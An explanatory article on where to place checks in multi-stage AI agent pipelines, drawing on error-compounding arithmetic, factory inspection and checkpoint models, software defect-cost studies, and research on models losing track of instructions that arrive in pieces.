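# Checking AI agent pipelines between stages or only at the end: how errors spread and how checkpoints contain them

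## What an agent pipeline is, and the two ways of checking it

An agent pipeline splits a long task into stages that run in order, with an AI agent at each stage working from what earlier stages produced. Microsoft, whose Agent Framework is a kit for building such systems, recommends pipelines for document review, data processing and other work in which each step builds on the one before. Because later stages depend on earlier ones, an early mistake can affect everything after it. Whoever runs a pipeline therefore has to decide whether to check for mistakes between stages or only at the end.

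A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a way to run code. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model itself directs the process, and calls a system a "workflow" when code written in advance fixes the path. Pipelines often combine the two, with stages in a fixed order and some freedom for the model within a stage.

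Suppose a city wants a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. A researcher agent searches for bus prices, energy use and repair costs, and writes notes. An analyst agent turns the notes into a comparison, a writer agent turns the comparison into a draft, and a reviewer agent reads the draft and approves it or objects. This pipeline has four stages and three hand-offs, the points where one stage's output passes to the next. In Microsoft's framework, each agent by default receives the previous agent's full conversation, including both the messages that agent was given and its replies, but a developer can restrict the hand-off to the replies. The analyst might then receive a table of prices without the web pages they came from.

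The bus report pipeline is a chain. Other systems route everything through one central agent (a star) or let many agents write to one another (a mesh). A system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others.

### Gates, end reviews and how to measure them

A checkpoint is any point in a run at which a program, a model or a person examines the work. (Software engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a program's state.) A gate is a checkpoint between stages that can stop the work, correct it or send it back before the next stage starts. Project managers have long used "gate" for a decision point between phases of a project, and Anthropic uses it for a programmatic check on an intermediate step. In Anthropic's example, a model writes an outline, the gate checks that the outline meets certain criteria, and a model then writes the document. An end review is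 a checkpoint on the finished output only, like the one the reviewer carries out in the bus report. The same agent would be a gate if it worked between the researcher and the analyst and could refuse the notes.

The catch rate of a check is the share of the errors present that it detects, and a false alarm is its rejection of correct work. Both matter more than the share of verdicts that are right. If 95% of stage outputs are correct, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. For this reason, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend measuring the probability that the checker accepts an output given that the output is wrong, which is one minus the catch rate. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many errors were present, so experimenters often deliberately put known errors into a run and track what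 happens to them, a method called fault injection.

The survival rate is the share of errors still in the final output. It does not necessarily equal one minus the catch rate, because an uncaught error can still disappear, for example if the writer happens to leave the wrong bus price out of the draft. A caught error can also survive if nobody acts on the warning.

An error usually takes more work to fix when it is found late. If the researcher copies a wrong price and the end review catches it, the researcher has to correct the notes, and then the analyst and the writer have to redo their stages. Repeating stages like this is called rework. A gate straight after the researcher would have reduced the rework from three stages to one.

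Rollback, which means returning a run to an earlier saved state and continuing from there, keeps the sound work done before the error. Wang and colleagues stress that it can restore a test database but can't unsend a message. If the analyst has already emailed a manufacturer asking for a quote on the wrong model of bus, rollback restores the analyst's notes but doesn't undo the email. The only option left for the email is compensation, an action that offsets the first one, such as a second email, and that can fail too.

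Against these savings stands review friction: the time, money and attention that checking takes, including waiting and interruptions.

### How errors compound

The usual argument for checking between stages starts from a short formula. If each of *n* stages is right with probability *p*, and one error anywhere spoils the result, then

P(the run succeeds) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

A pipeline of ten stages that are each 95% reliable is about 60% reliable overall (0.95¹⁰). Reliability engineers call the general rule Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. The reliability of a series of parts is the product of the parts' separate reliabilities, which need not be equal, so the series can be less reliable than its least reliable part.

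*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result, with ε as the chance of error at each step, and adds that (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn), which is easier to reason with. Here εn is the expected number of errors in a run. For ten stages at a 5% error rate, εn is 0.5 and the bound is about 61%, close to the exact figure.

The formula also gives the longest task a system can manage at a desired success rate *s*. Setting *pⁿ* equal to *s* and solving for the number of stages gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For at least an even chance of success, a pipeline can have up to 13 stages if each is right 95% of the time, 68 at 99%, and 692 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that once accuracy per step is high, a small improvement can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. A gate that removes most of a stage's errors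 has the same effect as making the stage more accurate, which is much of its appeal.

The formula rests on three assumptions: errors are independent, all errors are fatal, and no later stage repairs anything.

Independence means that the researcher's success on a given run gives no information about whether the analyst will succeed. Without independence, the pipeline's success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, even if each of the ten stages still succeeds 95% of the time. It is 95% if all ten stages fail on the same difficult 5% of tasks, and 50% if no two stages ever fail on the same task, because each stage then spoils a different 5%. Independent stages give about 60%. A wrong input can also make the next stage more likely to go wrong. This doesn't lower the success rate in the formula, because the first error has already made the run fail. It matters when errors can be repaired, because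 whoever repairs the run then has several to find.

Whether an error is fatal depends on what the result is for. Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. For example, the researcher misreads a column heading (fault), so the notes contain a wrong price (error), so the report recommends the wrong purchase (failure). But if the wrong price belongs to a bus that nobody would buy anyway, the recommendation doesn't change and there is no failure. If half of all errors were harmless in this way, a pipeline of ten stages at 95% each would succeed about 78% of the time instead of 60%.

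Checks are meant to get errors repaired, so the assumption that nothing is repaired no longer holds when they work. A later stage may also repair an error unprompted, as when the analyst notices that a price has one digit too many. Wang and colleagues show how much repair matters with a small model, using illustrative numbers, in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At every step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, the figure is about 60%. The evidence from actual pipelines tests each of the three assumptions.

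The formula doesn't by itself favor gates over an end review, though it is often taken to. If a gate after each of the ten stages catches 80% of errors, and every caught error is repaired correctly, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 1% and the run succeeds about 90% of the time. A single end review with no gates gives the same success rate if it catches each error with the same 80% chance and repairs it equally well, because one error in five still survives. Under these assumptions, checking early saves rework but is no more accurate than checking at the end.

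Checking between stages also causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects correct work 5% of the time, a single check at the end stops 5% of flawless runs, while ten checks between stages stop about 40% of them at least once.

Compounding alone therefore doesn't show that gates produce more accurate work. One possible reason they might is that a check may be more likely to catch the wrong price early, when it is one entry in a short table with no fluent prose around it. But a check could just as easily be more likely to catch it late, when the price has produced an absurd total that anyone would question. Another possible reason is that errors cause more errors, so that by the end review there are more to catch, or the report can only be fixed by starting over.

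### Four properties of a check

When a gate is compared with an end review, the two checks often differ in three ways besides timing.

The obvious property of a check is when it runs, but even this takes some care to establish. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a software kit that lets developers attach automatic checks, called guardrails, to agents. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. A developer who attached both to every agent in the bus report would therefore have no checks at the hand-offs between agents. A guardrail can also run in parallel with the agent's work, which reduces waiting but lets the work begin before the check has finished.

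Checks also differ in whether the checker can see the original sources. A reviewer who has only the draft can notice that two numbers in it conflict, but only a reviewer who also has the manufacturer's page can see that the draft gives a different price. Wang and colleagues argue that a model acting as judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did not use. Different evidence helps because the chance that two checks in a row both miss an error is the first check's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the errors that the first one missed*. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if they are independent. If both read the same faulty notes, the second may miss everything the first did, and together they still miss 20%.

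Checkers also differ in what they can do about an error. Some only detect it. A test suite reports a failure or a model judge gives a score, and the run continues unless something else acts on the result. Others can block an action, rewrite the work or return it to the stage that produced it. OpenAI's approval mechanism is one of the stronger checks. When an agent proposes a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, the run pauses and saves its state, a person or a policy approves or rejects the action, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. A gate that returns faulty notes to the researcher will probably look better than an end review that only grades the report, but much of its advantage may come from the power to return work, which an end review could also have.

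Finally, checks differ in who or what performs them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts the graders used for testing agents into code, models and people, and the same division works for checks on a live run. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid work that doesn't match the expected pattern. Models can handle open-ended text and some nuance, but they cost more than code, may grade the same work differently from one run to the next, and need calibration against human judgment. Expert human judgment is the standard for the other two, but it is slow and expensive. In the bus report, a few lines of code could confirm that the analyst's columns add up, but a model or a person would have to judge whether the maintenance figures come from a trustworthy source.

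To interpret a comparison of gates with end reviews, readers need to know four things about each check: when it happens, whether the checker can see the sources, whether the checker can correct or return the work, and who or what the checker is. If people who can see the sources and return work staff the gates, while a model that sees only the draft does the end review, better results from the gates are very little evidence about the effect of timing.

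### The wrong figure and the wrong task

The difference between errors of execution and errors of interpretation affects nearly everything above. In an error of execution, an agent makes a mistake in doing the right task, such as when the researcher miscopies a price or the analyst divides instead of multiplying. In an error of interpretation, an agent does the wrong task correctly. Suppose the city asked what it would cost to replace its diesel buses, meaning the cost over the vehicles' whole life, including electricity, repairs and charging stations. The researcher takes "cost" to mean the purchase price. The prices in the notes and the analyst's arithmetic are all correct, and the draft reports the result accurately. In 1957 the statistician Allyn Kimball proposed calling this an "error of the third kind", which he described as giving the right answer to the wrong problem.

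Checks that work well on execution errors can be useless here. A common one, the groundedness check, tests whether the retrieved sources support the claims in a text, and every line of the bus report would pass. The checker needs the city's original request as well as the sources. A second model that interprets "cost" the way the researcher did will confidently approve the work. If the wording of the request allows both readings, only the person who wrote it can say what they wanted.

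The formula also fits interpretation errors less well. They tend to arise at the start and pass through every later stage unchanged, so making the analyst or the writer more accurate doesn't reduce them, and an end review that finds one may have to send the whole report back to the beginning. Interpretation errors are not always easy to tell from slips. If the researcher records prices without sales tax, that could be a slip or a reading of what "price" means. Even so, a check's catch rate on wrong figures doesn't predict its catch rate on wrong tasks, and an average of the two can hide the fact that the check finds only one kind of error.

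For a given pipeline and a limited checking budget, which errors will a gate stop that an end review would miss or find too late, and is stopping them worth the resources the gate uses?

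## Factory lines and software projects: where to inspect when inspection costs money

Factories had to decide where to inspect long before AI agents existed. A part goes through a series of machines, any of which can spoil it, and an inspector can examine it after each machine or only at the end of the line. Every inspection costs money, but so does further work on a part that is already bad. Engineers and statisticians found exact answers by making strong assumptions, some of which agent pipelines don't meet.

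### Deming's rule for a single check

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality control, gave a rule for parts arriving at a factory in his book *Out of the Crisis*. A newsletter on quality control, SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), sets out the rule with Deming's own examples. Let *p* be the share of parts that are defective, *k₁* the cost of inspecting one part, *k₂* the cost of repairing a finished product with a bad part in it, and *k* the cost of finding a replacement part. The average cost per part is

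*k₁* + *pk* if the factory inspects every part, and

*p*(*k₂* + *k*) if it inspects none.

The difference is *k₁* − *pk₂*. The factory should therefore inspect every part if *p* is greater than *k₁*/*k₂*, and none if *p* is smaller.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a television, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the company was losing almost $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

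The rule assumes that the factory always tests the finished product, whether or not it inspects the parts. It therefore compares checking both between stages and at the end with checking only at the end, which is the choice pipeline operators usually have. It also assumes that a bad part always makes the product fail, a good part never does, and inspectors find every bad part they look at.

Suppose the researcher's notes in the bus report are wrong in 5% of runs, and fixing an error at the end review costs $4 more than fixing it immediately. A gate that catches every error in the notes is worth adding if it costs less than 20 cents per run. If it catches only 80% of errors, the limit is 16 cents. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, even a perfect gate is worth only 4 cents per run, so a gate that was worth its cost with the old model may not be with the new one.

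The defect rate also has to be steady. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means examining enough parts to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. If errors cluster, an inspector can check a few items to decide whether to check the rest, and partial inspection can be the cheapest policy. Agents' errors may well cluster, since a model that misreads one manufacturer's price table will probably misread the next table with the same layout.

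### Several stages in a row

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, studied where to inspect when there are several possible stages. They varied both the stages chosen and the share of items inspected at each one to find the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap. They showed that the cheapest plan is an "extreme-point solution", which in the basic case means inspecting either all the items at a given stage or none of them.

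The reason is easiest to see for a single stage, with inspection at all the other stages held fixed. If each inspection has a fixed price and each escaped defect a fixed cost, the total cost changes linearly with the share of items inspected at this stage, so inspecting only some of the items can't be cheaper than both inspecting all of them and inspecting none. For an operator who runs the same pipeline a hundred times a day, this means putting a gate at a given hand-off on every run or on no run, provided that the error rate is steady.

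The result reduces an infinite number of possible plans to a finite set of yes-or-no combinations, but twenty places to inspect still give more than a million of them. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* finds the cheapest combination by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and reusing their answers. The procedure works both when the factory must maintain a specified quality level and when each defective item that leaves the factory carries a fixed cost.

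### A pipeline with four stages

The number of checks to run depends on what each one costs. Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each of which costs 10 and fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. Checks are perfect and cost *c* each. When a check finds a failure, every stage since the last check runs once more, this time correctly.

With only an end review, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. A failure means redoing work worth 40, so the expected rework is 7.42. With a gate at the midpoint as well, each half of the pipeline has a 9.75% chance of failing, and a failure means redoing work worth 20, so the expected rework is 1.95 per half, or 3.90 in total. With a check after every stage, it is 0.50 per stage, or 2.00 in total.

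| Where the checks are | Rework plus checking | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End review only | 7.42 + *c* | 7.92 | 9.42 | 12.42 |
| Midpoint gate and end review | 3.90 + 2*c* | 4.90 | 7.90 | 13.90 |
| After every stage | 2.00 + 4*c* | 4.00 | 10.00 | 22.00 |

Checking every stage is cheapest when *c* is below 0.95, the midpoint gate is cheapest between 0.95 and 3.52, and end review alone is cheapest above 3.52. Checking after every stage therefore makes sense only if a check costs less than about a tenth of a stage. Three checks are never the single best choice, because they cost at least 2.95 + 3*c*, which only ties with the alternatives when *c* is exactly 0.95.

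Dynamic programming reaches the same answer step by step. Take *c* = 2, and count only checks and rework. The first stage, with a check after it, costs 2.50. For the first two stages, a single check after the second costs 3.95, compared with 5.00 for a check after each. For the first three, a single check after the third is cheapest, at 6.28. For all four, the last check comes after stage 4, and the remaining choice is where to put the previous one, if any. The total is lowest, at 7.90, when the previous check comes after stage 2. It is 8.78 if that check comes after stage 1 or stage 3, and 9.42 with no earlier check. Each total reuses the best cost already found for the earlier stages. With four stages, this takes about as much work as trying all eight layouts, but with 20 stages it takes 210 sums instead of about 524,000.

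The midpoint is the best place for a single gate only because the stages are equally unreliable. If the first stage fails 14% of the time and the other three fail 2% of the time each, a gate at the midpoint cuts expected rework from 7.62 to 3.94, while a gate directly after the first stage cuts it to 3.16. An operator who can afford only one gate therefore needs to know each stage's error rate, not just the pipeline's overall success rate.

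The example also assumes that a check can show that something has gone wrong since the last check, but not which stage failed. If every check also identified the first stage that failed, the run could restart from there, and expected rework with end review alone would fall from 7.42 to 4.76. Better diagnosis could then replace some of the checks between stages, because checking every stage would be cheapest only when *c* is below 0.48, and end review alone would be cheapest when *c* is above 1.81.

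### How often to save a long computation

Computing centers that relied on rollback to recover long jobs after a crash had to decide how often to save a job's state. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out a rule. If a save takes time *Tₛ* and failures come on average *T_f* apart, the best interval between saves is approximately

*T* = √(2*TₛT_f*).

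Young's formula gives the time between saves, *T*, that minimizes the total time lost to saving and to failures. If each save takes *Tₛ*, saving uses a fraction *Tₛ*/*T* of the running time. A failure wastes half an interval on average, so if failures are *T_f* apart on average, they waste a fraction *T*/(2*T_f*). The sum of these fractions is lowest when they are equal. For an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save a job and ran 14.72 hours between failures, Young calculated an interval of 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the formula for fifty years.

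Young assumes that someone notices a failure almost as soon as it happens. This is reasonable for a crash, but a wrong price in a table of notes gives no signal, and a copy saved after the mistake will contain it. If an error stays hidden until the next check, the whole interval of work is lost instead of half, and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. In the four-stage pipeline, errors come about once per 200 units of work. Checks that take 2 units of work should therefore come every √(2 × 200) = 20 units, or every two stages, which agrees with the table. Because of the square root, a check that takes four times as much work should be done half as often.

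### Imperfect checks and imperfect repairs

Real checks miss some errors, and a second attempt can fail too. For example, a pipeline might have ten stages that are each right 95% of the time, checks that catch 80% of errors, and one redo that is no more reliable than the original work.

With a gate after every stage, 95% of stages are right at first, and another 3.8% are wrong, get caught and come out right after the redo (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). Each stage therefore ends up right 98.8% of the time, and the whole run 88.6% of the time. With an end review, 59.9% of runs are right at first, and another 19.2% are wrong, get caught and come out right the second time (0.401 × 0.8 × 0.599), for a total of 79.1%.

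Gates had no such accuracy advantage when every repair worked. They have one here because redoing one stage succeeds 95% of the time, while redoing all ten succeeds only 60% of the time. Even an end review that caught every faulty run would reach only 83.9% with one redo. Allowing more redos closes most of the gap. If stages can be rerun every time a check reports a fault, gates reach 90.1% and end review 88.2%. The benefit of checking early is then mostly less rework, since gates require about 4% more stage work than a run with no redos and end review requires about 47% more.

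False alarms also lower the success rate, because a redo can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If every check rejects 5% of correct work, the success rate with one redo drops to 86.5% with gates and 77.9% with end review.

All of these comparisons except the one with a perfect end review make the large assumption that a gate catches wrong stage outputs as reliably as an end review catches wrong final results. If the end review catches 80% of faulty runs and the gates catch fewer than about 56% of faulty stage outputs, the end review produces more correct runs, again with one redo. Someone has to measure both catch rates in a given pipeline, because they can't be calculated.

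### Do late errors cost more to fix?

Deming's rule depends on how much more a late repair costs than an early one, and many software engineers believe it costs far more. Michael Fagan, who developed formal software inspections at IBM, wrote in 1976 that rework near an error's origin is 10 to 100 times less expensive than rework in the last half of the process. In a Fagan inspection, reviewers check a design or a piece of code against a list of common defects before meeting as a team. Fagan later said that his thinking about rework was shaped by his early career in hardware, where an error cast in silicon meant the manufacturer had to scrap the pieces, fix the design and run the lot again.

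The best-known data come from Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. According to one later summary of the book, fixing a requirements error costs 5 times as much in design, 10 times as much in coding and 50 times as much in testing as it does during requirements work. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites Boehm and Philip Papaccio (1988), who reported that requirements defects that reached users could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct as defects corrected close to where they arose.

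Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind these numbers and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They identified nine sources with real project data, but the data behind many of them were no longer available. In a published table of nine supposed studies of the effect, they found that only one entry used actual project data and four were fictitious examples.

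They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each defect, developers had recorded the phases in which it arose and was removed, and the time they spent fixing it. The median time to fix a design error was 11 minutes in design review and 13 minutes in system testing. For requirements errors, it was 13 minutes in requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. Times rose more steeply among the slowest fixes. The 90th percentile for requirements errors tripled, from 42 minutes in requirements review to 126 in system testing. The only increase statistically distinguishable from the rest was for planning errors, from 8 minutes to 24 when they remained until unit testing. Fix times varied so much that the tests could have missed a doubling, but they would very likely have detected a fiftyfold increase.

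The study's most important limit for the question of gates is that all 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work with a checklist and colleagues then inspect it. Developers removed 44% of the defects before coding began. The study therefore measured the cost of fixing errors that had got past gates, and it can't show what the same errors would have cost if nobody had checked the requirements or the design. Menzies and colleagues, two of whom worked for the institute that developed the method, argue that it mostly improves record-keeping and couldn't by itself eliminate a large effect. But they also list the method among the practices that engineers designed to remove risk early, so it is hard to rule out as the explanation.

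The projects were also smaller than the large systems behind Boehm's steepest figures. The median project had six people, lasted about two months and produced 4,200 lines of code, and Boehm's own data show a flatter curve for small systems. The 2016 data also stop at delivery, while the figure of 50 to 200 times is for defects that reached users. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies show increases of 40 to 100 times even before delivery, so at least some of the effect should have appeared. But their measure may hide part of it, because they divided the time spent on a task by the number of defects found in it, which averages a very time-consuming defect with the quick ones found alongside it.

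Menzies and colleagues suggest several explanations for the conflict: the effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, may appear only occasionally, may be confined to very large systems, or may have faded as tools and methods made old code easier to change. Most of these are compatible with a simpler account, that the extra effort of fixing an error late depends on how much later work relies on it and how hard that work is to redo. In a chip, everything depends on the design, and the manufacturer can't edit the silicon. In a small web portal, a mistaken requirement may affect a few files that a programmer can change in an afternoon. A study could test this account by recording project size, the amount of dependent work and whether the product had shipped, preferably including some projects that had no early inspections.

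By the same reasoning, fixing an error late in a fully automated pipeline should usually add only a modest cost. In the four-stage example, redoing the work after a first-stage error costs 10 if a gate catches the error immediately and 40 if the end review catches it, a ratio of 4. If all stages cost the same and rerunning a stage costs no more than running it the first time, the ratio can't exceed the number of stages. A ratio of 100 would require costs that this calculation leaves out, such as a purchase already made or an expert's day spent working out which stage went wrong. Pipeline operators can measure the ratio directly by putting the same error into repeated runs and correcting it at different stages.

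### Gates that decide whether to continue

The term "stage gate" comes from Robert Cooper, who created the Stage-Gate process for developing new products and first used the name in print in 1988. *The Stage-Gate Model* describes a gate before every stage, where senior managers decide whether to commit money and people to that stage. The usual outcomes are "go", "kill", "hold" and "recycle". Cooper compares the process to a poker game in which the bets get larger as the players learn more. He says his gates are for committing resources, not backward-looking status reviews, although his company, Stage-Gate, also describes them as quality-control checkpoints.

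An early gate can stop a project entirely, a benefit that the inspection models leave out. In the four-stage example, every run continues to the end and the only question is how much of it to repeat. But some runs aren't worth finishing, perhaps because the data the city needs don't exist. Stopping such a run after the first stage saves the cost of the other three, whereas an end review happens after all four have run.

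Cooper also distinguishes doing the right project from doing the project right, a distinction similar to the one between errors of interpretation and errors of execution. The managers at his gates can notice an error of interpretation more easily than an inspector with a checklist can, because they control the budget and have to decide whether the project still serves the business.

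## Unclear instructions: what happens when an agent guesses at the start

A misinterpretation can grow within a single stage, before there is a hand-off to check. If the city's request for the bus report doesn't specify what "cost" includes, the researcher agent has to ask or guess. If it guesses, its first notes depend on that guess, and it rereads those notes at every later step.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

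*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured what happens when a model gets the details of a task gradually instead of all at once. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. In one instruction, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister, if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four mention the sister, the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting.

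Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The tested model wasn't told that more details were coming. On most tasks it could reply with a question, a comment or an attempted answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or no shards were left. The tested model could therefore make several attempts, which should have made the test easier.

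The experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were Python programming, database queries, commands to software tools, math word problems, table captions and summaries of about 20 documents. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three conditions: the complete instruction, all the shards in a single list, and one shard at a time.

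Models scored an average of 39% lower when they received the instruction one shard at a time than when they received it complete. On database queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97% correct to 44%. When the models received all the shards in a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces lowered scores. The same two models showed no drop when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. The earlier translation stays correct as new sentences arrive, whereas a new condition in a programming task can change the whole program.

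Laban and Hayashi used the spread of each instruction's ten scores to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile, which is close to a model's best run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on small differences early in the conversation. Turning off most of the randomness in how a model picks its words makes its answers to complete instructions much more consistent, but here it still left a spread of about 30 points. An operator who gets a good result from one try at a vague request therefore knows little about how the next run will go.

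The models tended to answer too soon. On the programming and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempted answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Part of this difference may be an artifact, because a conversation ends with the first correct answer. If the researchers measured position against the conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt counts as late. But the answers also show signs of early guesses. On most tasks they grew longer from one attempt to the next, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions. This suggests that the models added to their old code instead of dropping the assumptions in it.

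A test of a possible remedy gives the clearest evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received instructions gradually. The average rose to 76.6 when the simulated user restated every detail in one last message, and to 90.9 when the same list of details was given at the start of a new conversation. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the gap of about 14 points between them seems to come from the guesses and half-finished answers in the earlier conversation.

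### Newer models and a rival explanation

*LLMs Get Lost* tested models that are now more than a year old, and researchers have since disputed its explanation and found ways to shrink the effect. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the drop in performance to models misreading what users mean, not to a lack of ability, and finds that rewriting users' messages before they reach the model recovers much of the loss. This objection matters less for an automated pipeline than for a chatbot, whose users can interrupt, because usually nobody is watching the pipeline to correct the researcher's first guess.

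*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap. Its method trains a model that receives instructions gradually to match the answers it gives when it receives them all at once. This worked on five models, including small Llama models, though the test sets had only about 100 instructions per task. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which uses the same experimental setting, also concludes from earlier work that training or handling the conversation history differently can reduce the loss. The effect is therefore not a fixed property of language models. It is still unclear whether it has shrunk in the strongest models of 2026, because success in training small models doesn't show how the large ones now behave.

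### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Ordinary slips can also spoil a stage from within, as a wrong guess can. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether such slips make later ones more likely, using a task that required no interpretation. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Accuracy per turn counts an answer as correct if the latest addition is right, even when the previous total was wrong, so a falling score means the model is making new mistakes more often.

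Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time, but by the 15th turn even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, possibly because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

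Both explanations were partly right. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

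This is direct evidence against the compounding formula's assumption that errors are independent. When one error raises the chance of the next, a gate that removes the first error also prevents some of the later ones.

The result was different for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Reasoning also let models do longer calculations in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not complete four additions, while the related reasoning model R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 completed 2,176.

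Yet reasoning gave no such protection in the experiment with gradual instructions, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. In the running-sum task, the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it can work out the answer without relying on its earlier totals. But the early turns of the snowball problem don't give the melting rate, so more reasoning can only produce a more elaborate guess. The two reasoning models also wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The experiments used different reasoning models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that reasoning helps more with mistakes in carrying out instructions than with mistakes in interpreting them.

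The researchers also read records of failed runs from three agent tests, whose tasks are messier than sums. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) resembled self-conditioning, but they caution that such judgments are subjective.

The attempted fixes help show what a gate should do after it finds an error. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals at each turn gave mixed results. Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. Removing old turns from the context worked better, but this is only possible when later steps don't need them. This result and GPT-4o's 14-point gap favor rolling back to a point before the error over adding a correction after it.

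### Asking before starting

The earliest gate is a question to the user before work begins. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of asking on 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each issue, removing details such as error messages and code. Agents then worked from the full issue, the short one, or the short one with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full text.

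Asking questions raised the share of issues resolved by up to 74% compared with working from the short issue alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 75 steps when it asked questions and 65 when it didn't. The benefit may be larger than measured for some models, because Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from what it had apparently learned about these public projects in training.

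Those agents had to ask, but in a second experiment each agent received a full or short issue at random and decided for itself whether to ask. This decision is a check on the instructions. The agent misses an error if it doesn't ask about a short issue, and raises a false alarm if it asks about a full one. A neutral prompt told agents they could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong prompt told them that asking was critical to success.

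| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | False alarms, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | False alarms, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

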